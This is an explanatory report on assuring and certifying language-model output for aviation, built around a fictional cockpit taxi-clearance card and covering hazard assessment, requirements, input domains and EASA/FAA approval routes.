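# Assuring controllable output from language models in safety-critical systems

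## What language models do and what safety certification asks of them

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and choosing one. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from vast amounts of text and can summarise a manual, answer a question or rephrase an instruction. Companies and researchers now propose them for cockpits, air traffic control, maintenance and medical devices, where a wrong sentence can contribute to harm. Before such a system enters service, its developer normally has to provide assurance, which consists of planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that the system meets its requirements. Certification is an authority's formal finding that the product meets the applicable rules.

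Assurance methods for aviation software were developed for code that programmers write line by line. A language model learns most of its behaviour from data, which causes many of the difficulties in certifying it.

A hypothetical assistant for airline crews displays taxi clearances as short cards in the cockpit. A ground controller speaks the clearance over the radio, speech-recognition software turns the audio into text, and a language model rewrites the text as a card. If the controller says "Norfield 412, taxi via Alpha and Bravo, hold short of runway two seven left," the card should show the callsign with "TAXI A, B. HOLD SHORT 27L" below it. The airport also has a parallel runway, 27R, and a card with the wrong letter could lead the crew across a runway that another aircraft is using.

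### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word may be a single token, while an unusual callsign may split into several. The model then receives the whole sequence so far, called the context, which has a maximum length. For the taxi card, the context holds the developer's instructions, the transcribed clearance and any part of the card the model has already written.

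From the context the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. Suppose the card so far reads HOLD SHORT 27, and the scores are 4 for L, 2 for R and 0 for C (centre), with every other token having negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises L to 98.2%. Doubling it to 2 lowers L to 66.5% and raises R, the wrong runway, to 24.5%.

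Decoding turns these probabilities into text. The simplest method always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the new token joins the context and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. Many current models write intermediate working before the answer, but they produce it by the same cycle.

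A low temperature makes the output less varied but not necessarily more accurate. If a noisy transcript had led the model to score R above L, the model would put 27R on the card almost every time at a temperature near zero.

The scores depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which are set during training. In the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case perhaps several thousand clearances paired with correct cards. Developers also fine-tune on people's ratings of answers, largely to shape the model's manner and helpfulness.

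A system prompt, by contrast, is text that the developer places at the start of the context, such as an instruction to write only the card and to use capital letters. It doesn't change the weights and affects the output only as additional context. It can therefore make a forbidden continuation very improbable, but it doesn't remove it from the vocabulary.

### How engineers assure conventional software

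The work starts with written requirements. A requirement for the taxi card might read, "The card shall show the runway designator, including any L, R or C, exactly as in the transcribed clearance." A good requirement is narrow enough that two people looking at the same card would agree on whether it passes.

Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect software behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that the software satisfies each one. They must also examine invalid inputs, equipment failures and degraded sensor data. A reviewer should also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there. Code that traces to no requirement is a problem even if every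 test passes, because nobody has stated what it is for.

Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. At a modest level of rigour, the tests must execute every statement. For the most critical airborne software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the tests never execute a branch, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be in the product.

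Configuration control keeps the evidence matched to the current version of the software. Every requirement, source file, compiler and test has an identified version, and nobody changes one without a recorded review.

In aviation, the effort put into development assurance depends on how much harm a malfunction could cause. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, lists five assurance levels in its AI certification glossary, from A, for functions whose malfunction could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect. According to the glossary, development assurance aims to give confidence that a system performs its intended function and is free of unacceptable unintended behaviour. For a language model, it is harder to establish that such behaviour is absent than that the model performs its intended function.

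### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Suppose a programmer writes the runway part of the taxi card by hand. The code finds the word "runway", reads two digits, and takes one of four branches: "left" gives L, "right" gives R, "centre" gives C, and anything else gives no letter. A reviewer can trace the branch for "centre" to the requirement it implements. Four tests run all four branches. If somebody later deletes a branch by accident, a test fails and the trace shows which requirement is no longer implemented.

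A language model could be given the same requirement. The program that runs the model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which are largely the same whatever the input. A single clearance may execute nearly every line, so the coverage tool could report close to 100% after one test, and the engineers still wouldn't know whether the model handles "centre" correctly. The weights determine the letter, and a reviewer has no established way to identify which of them implement the runway rule and check those against the requirement.

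If the fine-tuning examples contained thousands of left and right runways but hardly any centre ones, the model might write 27L for "two seven centre", even though no line of code was wrong. The requirement can still be traced to the model as a whole and to tests, but not to specific code that implements it. Fixing the error is also awkward, because adding centre-runway examples and retraining can change weights that affect left and right runways, so the earlier test results no longer show how the new version behaves. Military & Aerospace Electronics likewise treats retraining as a source of new certification questions.

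Removing randomness would not solve this problem. As The Air Current points out, a "frozen" model, one that no longer learns after installation, may be deterministic on suitable hardware, always giving the same output for the same input. Tests are then repeatable, but an assessor still can't tell from them what the model will write for an untested clearance, whereas the hand-written branch for "centre" covers every clearance that reaches it.

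Regulators have responded by assessing more than the program. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes assessments that cover the training data, the validation methods and the operating conditions that could affect performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for activities that build confidence that the training data is correct and complete and that the model performs well on data it was not trained on. This is a reasonable substitute for the missing link where an applicant collected and labelled the data itself. It works less well when a company buys a general-purpose language model whose supplier trained it on a large part of the web, because the buyer can inspect its own fine-tuning examples but may have little access to the rest of the training data.

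Explanation tools can help engineers investigate why a model produced an unexpected card, which may lead to a better data set or a tighter requirement. However, explaining one output does not provide a rule that covers all of them.

### Consistent tone, bounded behaviour and controllable output

Developers often call a language model "controllable", but the word has several meanings, and evidence that a model is controllable in one sense is poor evidence that it is in another.

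A language model's tone is consistent if its wording, register, urgency and expressed certainty stay within a written specification across inputs and throughout a conversation. Its behaviour is bounded if its outputs stay within a stated set of permitted forms, topics and actions. Its output is controllable if it changes in the intended way, and no other, when a designer or user changes a setting or instruction.

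Suppose the taxi card can be set to brief text, which uses letters for taxiways, or full text, which spells out their names. The card may also include one remark, which can only restate the clearance and must be calm and impersonal. The cards below are all set to brief, and each fails in a different way.

| Card text for the clearance to hold short of 27L | Tone | Bounds | Control | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
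| TAXI A, B. HOLD SHORT 27L. YOU REALLY MUST STOP THERE! | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| TAXI A, B. HOLD SHORT 27L. REQUEST 27R FOR A SHORTER TAXI. | Passes | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| TAXI ALPHA, BRAVO. HOLD SHORT 27L. | Passes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| TAXI A, B. HOLD SHORT 27R. | Passes | Passes | Passes | No |

The last card is the most dangerous. It has all three properties, in that it sounds right, obeys the format and responds to the setting, but it names the wrong runway. Correctness therefore needs its own requirements and tests. The words "only in that way" in the definition of controllable output also matter. A brief setting that dropped the hold instruction would have shortened the card as intended, but it would also have removed the line the crew most needed.

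Multiple-choice tests show on a larger scale that an answer can have the right form and still be wrong, since every valid answer is one of the listed options. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 such questions about airport ground operations, aviation rules and related subjects. The strongest model in its 29 June 2026 snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%, missing about one question in six. On ground operations, the subject closest to the taxi card, a group of 31 models had an average failure rate of 22.7%.

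The figure of around 95% for human experts comes from a small quiz at a conference, and Brooker and Hughes found mistakes in their own answer key, two of which they corrected. Copying a runway from a clearance is also a different task from recalling a regulation, and probably an easier one, so 22.7% isn't an error rate for the taxi card. Earlier research that they cite is more relevant to tone. It found that models frequently express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so a crew can't take a card's steady, assured wording as a sign that the runway is right.

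### Where aviation uses language models now

The uses differ in how directly the text affects decisions about an aircraft. Some don't involve a language model at all, since companies also apply the label "AI" to many other technologies.

The use of language models is most settled in office and engineering work. In May 2026 Airbus agreed to license the products of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The Airbus statement in MD80.it's *Airbus stringe una partnership con Mistral AI per rafforzare l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) lists automatically producing technical documents and supporting engineers during development, testing and certification. Work has begun in some of these areas. Airbus is only exploring the use of models on board aircraft, and its example is object recognition, which doesn't involve generating text. A later Aviation Week article, *Airbus'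 Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026), adds pilot assistance to the early targets.

Airline planning is moving the same way. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* covers new software agents that make recommendations on crew scheduling and disruptions. Human operators decide whether to follow them. In July, Jeppesen ForeFlight also launched ClearNOTAMs, which rewrites coded NOTAMs (official notices about matters such as closures and hazards) as plain-language summaries for pilots and keeps the originals available. Summarizing text like this is a typical use of language models, though AVweb doesn't identify the model behind ClearNOTAMs.

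Advisory assistants, which offer guidance to a pilot or mechanic who then decides, are mostly in trials. EASA's AI conference in August 2025 featured several projects, one of which definitely uses a language model. EASA (2025) describes this project as the Lufthansa Group's "investigation" of a troubleshooting assistant. The work runs under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which lets companies explore real-life solutions with the agency but does not approve the assistant for service.

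The conference also included JARVIS and DARWIN, two European research projects on digital assistants. JARVIS's cockpit assistant, from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, closely resembles the taxi card. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, tested it in a simulator with 21 commercial pilots. The assistant followed their radio exchanges with controllers and helped them with clearances during taxi and take-off. Following radio speech requires some form of language processing, but DLR mentions only "various AI algorithms", and CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, on the European Commission's research site, doesn't mention a language model either.

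DARWIN appears further from being a language model. CORDIS describes its decision platform as "rule-driven, transparent, and explainable", and the project adds machine-learning monitors of the pilot's condition and workload. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the partners have since flown the system with crews on board in simulated emergencies. Neither project is good evidence that language models are ready for the cockpit.

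Research offers better examples. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents a language-model tool that advises pilots, for instance by suggesting an alternate airport based on a system failure and the weather, and reports an initial evaluation by professional pilots. At the US Air Force Test Pilot School, 24 students flew a Learjet 25 with and without a Stanford assistant that searches manuals and returns guidance within seconds. The researchers were still analysing the results in early 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA showed a cockpit decision aid called FOR-DEC AI among ten finalists in a competition, and that its maker insists the pilot remains the decision-maker. EASA's first AI rules for aviation were still a proposal at that time.

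Operational functions, in which the output directly affects what an aircraft does, are even rarer. Merlin Labs has flown a Cessna Caravan with a system that uses a natural-language model to process a mock controller's speech and replies by radio. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* describes a flight in which the aircraft carried an "experimental" label and turned only after the test pilot said "Authorize".

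None of these projects is a certified function that presents a language model's words to an airline crew as an instruction. The taxi card would be such a function. A crew taxiing at night through an unfamiliar airport is likely to steer by the display, though the card's maker might prefer to call it advisory because the pilots also hear the controller.

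## Defining the function, its hazards and the requirements on the output

The harm a wrong taxi card could do depends on what the card shows, when it appears and what else the crew can check it against, even if the card is called advisory. The developer therefore starts by writing down the card's function.

The assistant, its airport and its requirements are fictional. The language model extracts the action, callsign, taxiways, runway and hold-short limit from the transcribed clearance. The hold-short limit is the point the aircraft may not pass without further permission. All five fields are critical slots, meaning that an error in any of them can cause harm. Ordinary code arranges them on the card, and the model writes the optional remark.

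*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes a similar chain, in a simulation of Frankfurt Airport, for controllers who direct aircraft around the parking areas. In one example the recogniser writes "four to two" for "four two two" and "holding short" for "hold short", but the software still extracts the right callsign, route and stopping point. Some transcription errors are therefore harmless. The Frankfurt system extracts commands with hand-written rules and shows them to the controller who spoke them, whereas the taxi card goes to pilots, who can compare it only with what they heard.

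### Finding the hazards

A functional hazard assessment examines what could happen if a function failed or gave a wrong result. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on systems in large aeroplanes, engineers should do this early and update it as the design develops. They can start before choosing a model, because a card showing the wrong runway has the same effect whatever produced it.

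Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, assessed software that recognises callsigns and commands for approach and en-route controllers. For each of four uses, they drew the sequence of messages between people and equipment, then reviewed the diagram with operational experts to find where an unsafe situation could begin. They identified eight hazards and assessed each one's effect on operations, severity and tolerable frequency. They then looked for the causes of each hazard and, separately, worked upwards from individual component failures. *Examples of Functional Hazard Assessment* covers controller–pilot data link and surface movement guidance, two existing functions that resemble the taxi card.

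The same exercise for the taxi card reveals hazards besides the wrong runway. A callsign error could send Norfield 412 along a route meant for Norfield 421, and a missing hold-short limit would leave a route with no stopping point. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same consequences for ground instructions at Singapore's Changi Airport. For the study, five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much each item matters to safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Callsigns scored 1.00, runways and conditions (such as movement limits) 0.95, taxiways 0.90 and greetings 0.05.

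These ratings vary with the group and the task. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India about a wider range of instructions, and gave callsigns and runways a weight of 1.00 but conditions 0.50. A condition in flight might be "after passing RIVER", while on the ground it is often the instruction to stop, which may explain the gap. Developers shouldn't use either set of weights to excuse an omission, because a card that is right except for a missing hold-short limit is still dangerous.

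False certainty is harder to spot on the screen. If static covers the last word of "two seven left", the model may still fill in a runway letter, and the card will look as definite as any other. *Safety Aspects* lists overconfidence among the risks for controllers, although one participant in the Frankfurt trials commented that errors were always visible. Controllers know what they said, but pilots who missed the last word have nothing to compare the card with.

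A late card can also mislead. The models in the Changi test, which ran on their suppliers' online services, took between 3.4 and 20 seconds on average to process a transmission. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots covers about 26 metres in 3.4 seconds and 155 metres in 20 seconds. The controller may have changed the clearance by then, and the old card would still look valid.

Showing no card is usually safer than showing a wrong one, since the crew still has the radio. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe two trials that handled this trade-off differently for callsigns. One aimed for almost no wrong callsigns and accepted that the system might recognise only 50–85% of all callsigns. The other aimed to recognise more than 97% while keeping errors below 1%. The first approach is the better starting point for a taxi card, though a crew that often gets no card may stop looking for one.

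### Severity classes and probability targets

Engineers classify each failure condition by severity. A failure condition is the effect of a malfunction on the aircraft or its occupants. The relevant rules are 14 CFR 25.1309 in the United States and CS 25.1309 in Europe. The FAA has harmonised its severity and probability terms with EASA's.

| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
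|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
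| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

An applicant doesn't have to show by calculation that minor conditions meet their figure. For catastrophic conditions, meeting the figure is not enough, because no single failure, however unlikely, may cause such a condition.

The taxi card matters for only a few minutes of each flight. When a failure matters only in certain phases, the FAA applies the target per flight, regardless of the flight's length. If a wrong runway is a hazardous condition, the allowance is about 10⁻⁷ per flight. With four cards per flight, that leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per card, or one in 40 million. If the condition is only major, the allowance is one in 400,000 per card.

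These are targets for failure conditions. DO-178C, the standard for developing airborne software, sets no numerical failure rate for the software itself. The assurance level determines only which development and verification activities the developer must complete. DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, says these activities aim to limit the likelihood of development errors. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that the standard takes this approach because engineers can calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its mechanical and electronic parts, but have no agreed way to do so for design errors.

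A table in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists a failure rate beside each assurance level, so a reader could mistake 10⁻⁹ for a requirement on level A code. An AI paper that quotes 10⁻⁹ as DO-178C's failure rate for software has made this mistake.

A language model's mistakes have features of both design errors and random failures. The same transcript can produce the same wrong card every time, as with a design error, but across thousands of different transcripts the mistakes occur at a rate that testers can estimate. The FAA offers its probability figures only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. An applicant who wanted to use a measured error rate would have to persuade the authority that the test clearances resembled real traffic.

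### What the crew and other systems can catch

The severity of a wrong card also depends on whether anyone catches the error. The pilots have heard the clearance and read it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Runway signs and lights give the pilots further chances to notice an error. The FAA lets an applicant count the crew's ability to correct a failure, and similar functions in other systems, as reasons for a lower severity class. The applicant must also consider anything that makes the effects worse, such as bad weather. Optional equipment is classified the same way as required equipment. Autoflight systems, for example, are optional but can still have catastrophic failure conditions.

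The card's maker might therefore argue that a wrong runway on the card is a major failure condition, provided the crew works from the radio and uses the card as a reminder. If the airline let the card replace the pilots' own notes, the same error could become hazardous or catastrophic. The maker would need the authority's agreement either way.

This argument depends on when the card appears. If the card appears before the readback and the pilot reads from it, the controller can hear "two seven right" and correct it. If it appears a few seconds later, the pilot may already have read back "two seven left" correctly. The crew then has a card showing 27R that the controller has had no chance to check.

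The FAA limits how much an applicant can rely on the crew. Crew action must not take the place of sound design, and specialists must verify that pilots will recognise the problem and can reasonably correct it in time. Pilots have little to help them recognise a wrong card that looks exactly like a right one. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. An applicant that measures one wrong card in 10,000 therefore can't assume that pilots catch 99% of them and claim that only one card in a million is wrong and uncaught. Instead, if the specialists are satisfied, the analysis can treat the correction as successful; if not, the system or the crew's task has to change.

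The checks may also fail together. Static that garbles the transcript also makes it harder for the pilots to hear the runway, so they may depend most on the card when it is least reliable. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, so an applicant can't assume that the crew's hearing counts as a second barrier.

### How much freedom to give the model

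A developer can remove some hazards by giving the model less to write.

| Design | What the model does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approved message | Picks from a list that people have reviewed | It picks the wrong message, or none fits |
| Filling slots | Enters values in a fixed form | It enters a wrong value or omits one |
| Rewriting verified content | Rephrases facts that other software has checked | The new wording changes or drops a fact |
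| Writing free text | Composes the whole card | Any of these errors, as well as unwanted advice, invented facts or an unsuitable tone |

An approved list works well for fixed notices but soon becomes unmanageable for routes. If the airport has 20 taxiways and four runway designators, and a route uses one to four taxiways, there are 673,680 possible combinations, although the airport's layout would rule out most of them. One form with slots covers them all. A formal grammar can keep the model to that form, but it can't stop the model from filling the slots with the wrong values.

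Rewriting gives more natural text, which software can check against the verified facts, but comparing sentences is harder than comparing fields. "Hold short of 27L" and "cross 27L, then hold" refer to the same runway but have opposite meanings for a crew approaching it. Free text makes this problem worse because the checking software must also work out the intended message. Free text may be useful for a troubleshooting assistant, where nobody can list every question in advance, but a taxi clearance doesn't need it.

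The taxi card uses slots for the clearance, approved messages for refusals and rewriting for the remark. Only the remark gives the model a real choice of words.

### Turning tone, bounds and control into requirements

"The card shall sound professional" is too vague to test. Controlled languages, which restrict vocabulary and grammar, offer a more precise starting point.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes standard radio phrases with fixed uses. ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English is a controlled language for aerospace maintenance documents. Its dictionary generally gives each approved word one meaning, so "follow" means "come after" and never "obey". The standard limits sentences in procedures to 20 words, and companies can add their own technical terms. The taxi card uses ICAO phrases for clearances and Simplified Technical English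 for the remark and notices.

Some aspects of tone need their own rules. The card must not include small talk, and it may show EXPEDITE, the standard word for asking a crew to hurry, only if the controller used it. Uncertainty needs fixed wording, because a model free to choose its own might write PROBABLY 27L, which the crew cannot safely act on.

To set the bounds, the developer lists the permitted actions: TAXI, HOLD SHORT and HOLD POSITION. Instructions to cross a runway, line up, take off or land are outside the function. Instructions to give way are also outside it, since the card has no slot for the other aircraft. If a transmission contains any of these instructions, the system must refuse the whole transmission, because a card that left out the runway crossing but kept the rest of the route would look complete.

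Contradictions need a similar rule. The Frankfurt software discards every "taxi to" command in a transmission that appears to name two destinations, because it can't determine which is right. The taxi card withholds the whole clearance and prompts the crew to check.

The card has two settings. One switches between brief and full text, and the other turns the remark on or off. Neither setting may affect the clearance or a refusal.

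| No. | Requirement | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The card shall show the action, callsign, taxiways in order, runway and hold-short limit as they appear in the transcript, with none added or left out. | Program |
| R2 | The system shall show a card only if the full callsign in the transcript matches the aircraft's own. | Program |
| R3 | If any other slot that the action requires is missing, has conflicting values or depends on a word that the recogniser marks as doubtful, the system shall show only CLEARANCE UNCERTAIN. ASK ATC. | Program |
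| R4 | The card shall contain no action except TAXI, HOLD SHORT and HOLD POSITION. If the transcript contains any other movement instruction, the system shall show only NO CARD. USE RADIO CLEARANCE. | Program |
| R5 | The card shall appear within two seconds of the end of the transmission or not at all, and shall disappear when the controller next calls the aircraft. | Program |
| R6 | The card shall use only words on the approved list, with no greeting, apology, personal pronoun or exclamation mark, and shall show EXPEDITE only if it is in the transcript. | Program |
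| R7 | The remark shall restate the clearance calmly and shall not make it sound more urgent or more certain than the transcript supports. | Human |
| R8 | Switching between brief and full shall change only how the card writes taxiway names. Turning the remark on or off shall change nothing else. | Program |

R7 needs human judgement because approved words can still make an unsuitable remark. HOLD SHORT 27L three times in a row would pass a word-list check but sound like an emergency. RUNWAY 27L CONFIRMED implies a check that nobody has made. A controller and an airline pilot could each judge a sample of remarks against a written question, and a remark would fail if either objected.

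The program that checks R1 also needs people to label the correct slots in the test clearances, and a rule for what counts as a match. In their readback tests, Chang and colleagues accept filler words and different ways of writing a number, but treat BAW132 in place of BAW123 as a critical error. The taxi card's program should likewise accept 27L for "two seven left" and reject 27R.

A card can meet R1 and still be wrong if the recogniser wrote "right" when the controller said "left". R1 is a fair requirement on the language model because the model never receives the audio. For the complete system, the card must match what the controller said, and the probability target for the failure condition applies to mismatches between the two.

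The two-second limit in R5 is a placeholder. A real developer would watch crews in a simulator to find out when they read back the clearance and when they look at the card.

### Describing the inputs the model must handle

These requirements mean little without an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions and inputs for which the developer intends the model to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA makes this description central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. The paper proposes a table format and applies it to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. Collision avoidance mostly involves quantities such as distance and speed, for which an engineer can state a minimum and a maximum, but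 some properties of speech are harder to describe this way.

A first version for the taxi card might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Property | Inside the domain | Sign that an input is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | English from controllers with the language backgrounds represented in the test recordings | No direct sign; the recogniser may report low confidence |
| Noise | Speech at least 15 decibels above the background, with one person transmitting | Weak signal or overlapping voices |
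| Phrases | ICAO phrases and a reviewed list of local variants | Words or word orders that match no entry |
| Traffic density | Up to 12 transmissions a minute on the frequency | A count of recent transmissions |
| Airport | One named airport with its current taxiway names | A taxiway that is not on the map |

The last column matters because the system can withhold a card only if it can detect that the input is outside the domain. Accent is the difficult case because a new controller may have an accent that the developer never recorded, and the recogniser may assign high confidence to a wrong transcription. The developer can reduce this risk by testing with a wide range of speakers, but the system still can't reliably detect an unfamiliar accent and withhold the card.

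Listing non-standard phrases is slow work but needs no new technology. DLR's *A mutual understanding* describes how 22 partners from 15 European countries agreed in 2018 on common rules for interpreting radio messages. Under such rules, "short of two seven left" and "hold short runway two seven left" can map to the same slots. The developer also has to decide how to handle corrections. If the controller says "two seven left, correction, two seven right", the transcript contains both runways, and R3 would produce the uncertainty notice unless the domain includes a tested rule for the word "correction".

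Traffic density affects the other properties. Busy controllers tend to speak faster, shorten callsigns and combine instructions, and two people are more likely to transmit at once. Tests that vary noise, phrasing and traffic one at a time could miss the combinations that cause problems in heavy traffic. Testing on clean transcripts is not enough either. In the Changi test, Chang and colleagues got no fully correct results when speech recognition supplied the text.

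Recordings of ordinary traffic may also contain too few dangerous cases. Runways made up only 1.4% of the labelled items in the Changi data, although the controllers rated them among the most important. Chang and colleagues also removed transmissions without an identifiable callsign, which a system in service would receive. The taxi card's developer would need to collect or stage many more runway and hold-short instructions, including clipped transmissions that should produce no card.

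## Choosing an approval route in aviation

The taxi card now has a function, eight requirements and a first description of its inputs. Its maker next has to agree with an aviation authority on what evidence will show that the language model meets those requirements. The maker could treat the model as ordinary airborne software, keep it on the ground as a development tool, follow EASA's framework for AI, use a draft industry standard, or work out a method with the FAA for this one project. These routes overlap, and none fits a language model neatly.

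### Certifying the model as ordinary airborne software

The conventional route mainly uses two standards. ARP4754B, from the standards organisation SAE, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers assess a function's hazards, assign the function an assurance level, and then assign a level to each hardware or software item that performs it. DO-178C covers the software items. According to The Air Current, regulators accept ARP4754 as a means of compliance, or a way of meeting a regulation. An applicant may propose another means but has to persuade the authority that it is good enough.

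Much of the taxi card suits this route. Programmers write the code that arranges the slots, drives the display, loads the weights and multiplies the matrices, and DO-178C works for all of it. For the weights, however, the route is difficult. DO-178C expects engineers to refine a high-level requirement such as R1 into low-level requirements, each detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information, and nobody knows how to refine R1 into requirements on individual weights.

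The difficulty of this route depends on the assurance level. Level D, for minor failure conditions, requires tests against the high-level requirements but not structural coverage. Level C, for major conditions, adds checks on the low-level requirements and tests that execute every statement. A language model could plausibly reach level D, but a wrong runway on the taxi card is at least a major condition, so the card needs level C or higher, where the route becomes difficult.

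Researchers have taken smaller networks somewhat further. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites projects that made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, including a classifier for runway signs, and concludes that higher levels need methods specific to AI. A sign classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so engineers can test each label and count how often the network confuses one with another. The taxi card's model is more like this classifier when it fills slots than when it writes a remark.

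ARP4754B lets the applicant develop one part to the full level and another to a lower one if the parts are independent and a wrong card can reach the crew only when both go wrong. For a hazardous condition, that might mean level B for a checker in ordinary code and level D for the model. The checker doesn't have to interpret the whole clearance, because confirming a proposed answer is often easier than finding one. It can confirm, for example, that the transcript names exactly one runway and that the card shows the same one. But the model and the checker use the same transcript. If the speech recogniser writes "right" for "left", the model can put the wrong runway on the card and the checker will pass it, so the applicant can claim independence only for errors that arise after transcription.

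### Keeping the model on the ground as a development tool

A language model that helps engineers build the taxi card, but never runs in the aircraft, comes under DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools. Qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

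| What the language model does | What happens to its output | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts display code | Engineers review and test it as if a colleague had written it | None |
| Generates display code | It goes into the aircraft without the usual review and testing | TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on the software's assurance level |
| Grades test remarks in place of the human judges | Engineers accept the grades | Usually TQL-5 |

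In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes a similar position on AI-based tools. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Spot checks do not count as full verification, because an engineer who reads one in ten of the model's test cases has not verified the rest.

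Guidance on AI tools is still developing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows it as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024–2027. Until that guidance is published, qualifying a language model under DO-330 raises much the same problem as certifying one under DO-178C, since the stricter tool levels also require traceable requirements and design. Verifying the model's output will usually take less work than qualifying the model.

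The exemption for tools covers work that engineers can check before anyone depends on it. It does not cover the model in the cockpit, even if pilots verify every card against what they heard, because they have only seconds to do so and static may have affected both the card and their hearing.

The tool route does suit one part of the function, which is writing the remarks. The model could draft a few hundred remarks in the office, a controller and a pilot could review each one, and the aircraft could carry only the approved list. The crew would lose little by having a fixed list, since a remark can only restate the clearance. Slot extraction can't be handled this way because its input is speech that nobody has heard yet.

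### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications by how the work is divided between the system and its user. Its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities gives four levels, and the table adds examples from a fictional airport.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Counting non-standard phrases in recorded clearances |
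| 1 | Supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | The taxi card |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Loading the cleared route into a steering system that the crew can override |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Taxiing the aircraft without a pilot |

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 essay on EASA's latest draft, describes how the agency divides Level 1 into 1A, for systems that help people perceive or understand something, and 1B, for systems that help them choose. The taxi card belongs in 1A because it shows what the controller said and recommends nothing. A card that suggested a shorter route would belong in 1B.

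A failure can be severe even at a low AI level. For example, a Level 1A card that shows the wrong runway can contribute to a collision, so the depth of EASA's scrutiny depends on the assurance level as well as the AI level. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the maker has to show that the crew has a workable role, with suitable training and a way to recover from errors.

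### Three EASA documents and their status

EASA has published three texts that an applicant could mistake for one another.

| Document | Published | Standing | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance without binding force | Left to later issues |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Left to a later extension |
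| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Within scope, according to a secondary account |

Issue 02 contains objectives for Levels 1 and 2 and covers only machine learning and deep learning. EASA places generative AI based on large language models in a separate category, "hybrid AI", which is for combinations of techniques. Most of the objectives still make sense for a language model because it is a deep-learning system, but an applicant couldn't claim that EASA wrote them with language models in mind.

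EASA may still refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item (CRI), a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how a project will handle an issue that existing rules don't cover. An applicant can therefore use the paper's objectives before they become law, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval.

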